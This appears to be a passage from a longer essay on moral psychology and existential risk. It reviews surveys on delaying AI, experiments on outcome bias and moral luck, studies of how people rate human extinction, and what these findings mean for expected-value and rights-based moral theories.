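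Eighty percent of Australians surveyed would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 percent. If "catastrophe" means that everyone dies, the delay saves 360 million lives in expectation. But if AI would otherwise have prevented all of the world's 62 million deaths a year, the delay also leads to 620 million deaths, more than it prevents among people now alive. The delay saves more lives than it loses if AI would prevent fewer than about 58 percent of those yearly deaths. Most Australians presumably do not expect AI to prevent all deaths, so their answer may be consistent with maximizing expected value.

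Ninety-four percent of the survey's respondents said that AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which Noetel puts at a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight. This result is harder to interpret. Respondents were probably expressing a general wish for high standards, since few can have had that figure in mind, and nothing in AI corresponds to a single flight. Noetel does not give the questions' exact wording, and answers about a "catastrophic" risk could change a good deal depending on how the term is defined.

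### Judging a decision by its outcome

In 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described "outcome bias", the tendency to rate the same decision as worse when it turns out badly. Many later experiments have found a similar effect on moral judgements. Philosophers discuss it as "moral luck". If two equally drunk people drive home and only one hits a child, many people seem to blame that driver more, although the difference between them was due to chance.

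Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, tested whether people still judge someone more harshly for a bad outcome when they can compare the case with one that ended well. In their first scenario, two mothers, Anna and Beth, each leave a two-year-old son beside a full bath for five minutes to answer the phone. Anna returns to find her son drowned, and Beth finds hers standing where she left him. In one group of 196 Americans, each person read about only one of the mothers, while another group of 95 read about both.

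The table reports the effect of the outcome as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average ratings divided by how much individual ratings typically vary. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Judgement | Effect when people read one story | Effect when people read both | Share who rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong it was | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
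| How blameworthy she is | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| How impermissible it was | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| How much punishment she deserves | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

The effect on permissibility was too small to distinguish from chance in either group. A second scenario, about a toymaker who does not test his paint for lead, produced a similar pattern. Among 254 people who read a single version, the effect on punishment was 1.07, but the effects on wrongness and blame were only about a third as large. When 320 others read both versions, 83 percent blamed the lucky and unlucky toymakers equally, and 55 percent would have punished them equally.

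To find the cause, Kneer and Machery ran a further experiment with 566 people. Those who read about Anna put the chance of an accident at 59 percent on average, while those who read about Beth put it at 47 percent. The two groups gave similar ratings of how much the mother knew, but those who read about Anna agreed more strongly that she should have realised the danger. Kneer and Machery attribute these differences to hindsight bias, which makes an event seem more predictable once it has happened. People therefore judge the unlucky mother more negligent and blame her more.

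Psychologists disagree about how much blame depends on the result of an action. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, describes earlier experiments by Fiery Cushman in which judgements of wrongness depended mainly on what a person wanted and believed, while blame and punishment depended much more on the result. In Kneer and Machery's studies, blame followed the same pattern as wrongness, and only punishment depended more on the result. The findings may differ because Cushman asked how much people would "blame" someone, whereas Kneer and Machery asked how "blameworthy" the person was.

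### How bad people think extinction would be

Parfit thought that most people would see less difference between his two nuclear wars than between peace and the smaller war. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this using a smaller catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, the 80 percent catastrophe and extinction. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the first two or the last two differed more. The table gives the share who chose the last two, meaning that they found extinction uniquely bad. The researchers randomly divided 1,251 British and 855 American adults among the versions.

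| What participants considered | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes with no further detail | 23% | 19% |
| The same outcomes for zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| A very long and extremely happy future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when they answer without prompting. Schubert and colleagues think that participants focus on the victims and overlook the long-term consequences. They warn that the answers may not be people's considered views, because participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. In a group of 71 people who had made preventing such disasters their main cause, some saw only the basic version. Of those who did and who ranked the outcomes as expected,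 86 percent found extinction uniquely bad.

The majority's answer is not necessarily a mistake, however. The smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion people and extinction kills 1.6 billion more, so anyone who counts only deaths should judge the first difference to be greater. An equivalence view such as Jan Narveson's implies the same. The reminder about the future may have corrected an oversight, but it also directed people towards one side of a philosophical dispute. Even with the reminder, most American participants still judged the first difference to be greater.

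### Large numbers and small probabilities

People's answers about extinction are also hard to reconcile with one another. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans how likely extinction was within 100 years, and how likely it would have to be for preventing it to become society's highest priority. The median answers were 5 percent and 30 percent. Among 143 people in China, the medians were 15 and 40 percent.

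Going by the figures they gave, 71 percent of the Americans did not think extinction likely enough to be the top priority. Yet 63 percent of them agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general", so at least a third gave conflicting answers. When another 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind law and order and ahead of transport.

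Coleman and colleagues then tried to make the scale of extinction more vivid. They first asked half of 1,000 participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Answering this question first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. But it made no detectable difference to how participants would divide resources between preventing extinction and needs such as healthcare and education.

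In another experiment, with 568 people, half received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. Most learned the method, with 85 percent getting at least two of three practice problems right. The training did not change their priorities either, although their median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 12 to 5 percent.

These results suggest that people do not set their priorities by multiplying probabilities by losses, but they do not show that the priorities are wrong. Someone may put healthcare first because governments know how to improve it, or because people who are already suffering have a stronger claim to help.

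### When a gamble succeeds

If 1,000 laboratories each take the same 1-in-1,000 risk of a local disaster, on average one laboratory will have one. The public will condemn that laboratory and probably never hear about the risks the other 999 took. If blame comes mainly after harm, careless people have little reason to change, and their successes may even give them a reputation for good judgement.

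The bath experiments are more hopeful, because they suggest that people who know the facts still condemn a risk that caused no harm. Readers who learned only about Beth, whose son was safe, rated the wrongness of her conduct 5.2 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for Anna's. The gap was larger for punishment, where Beth scored 3.2 and Anna 4.6. These readers knew what Beth had done, but outsiders seldom learn about a risk that causes no harm. Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers matter partly because they help people learn about dangers before anyone is hurt.

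An accident can be a good reason to reconsider how dangerous an act was. Before the test run, an observer might think its risk was equally likely to be one in a million or one in 100. If the observer could somehow survive an accident, the higher figure would become 10,000 times as likely as the lower one. Harsher judgments after a disaster may therefore be partly rational. A safe result, as at Trinity, is only weak evidence that the risk was low, so it gives almost no reason for leniency. Negligence also depends on what the director could have known beforehand, which the outcome doesn't change.

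Hindsight can also be unfair to people whose decisions ended badly. After Castle Bravo, it was easy to think that the designers should have expected lithium-7 to react. Most people in the experiments judged consistently once they saw both outcomes, so an inquiry into an accident could similarly compare the decision with equally risky ones that ended well. For the test run, the inquiry would have to take place before the run itself.

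### Whether the findings undermine moral theories

Philosophers often support a theory by appealing to people's reactions to cases, so evidence that those reactions are unreliable could weaken the theory. The experiments on luck do little to weaken the view that people have a right not to be put at risk. On that view, imposing some risks is wrong even when no harm follows, and most participants judged the lucky and unlucky agents equally wrong. This supports the view only to a limited extent, because participants thought an accident was about as likely as not. Their answers are weak evidence about one-in-a-million risks, which rights theorists disagree about most.

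Insensitivity to numbers is a bigger problem for anyone who rejects expected value because its conclusions feel wrong. If people's priorities hardly respond to the difference between a city and the whole world, their feeling that a small chance of extinction can wait deserves little trust. But defenders of expected value also rely on intuitions, including that losing future generations would make extinction far worse. Most people shared that intuition only after reading about a wonderful future. Defenders also cannot attribute all the disagreement to ignorance, because people who had just learned the method kept their priorities.

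The usual reply to such arguments is that the origin of a judgement does not show that it is wrong. A bridge that someone fears because of a bad dream may still be unsafe. Nautilus' *How Considering False Histories Changes Our Moral Judgments* suggests that people judge by outcomes because, in ordinary life, somebody is often responsible when things go badly. A habit with that origin can still lead to correct verdicts.

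To discredit a judgement as evidence, a critic has to show that people would make it whether or not it was true, and even then the judgement could be true. Kneer and Machery come close to discrediting the extra blame people place on someone whose act causes harm through bad luck, because most people withdraw that blame once they compare the case with one in which the same act causes no harm. Nobody has shown anything similar for the beliefs that it is wrong to endanger people without their consent and that more deaths are worse than fewer.
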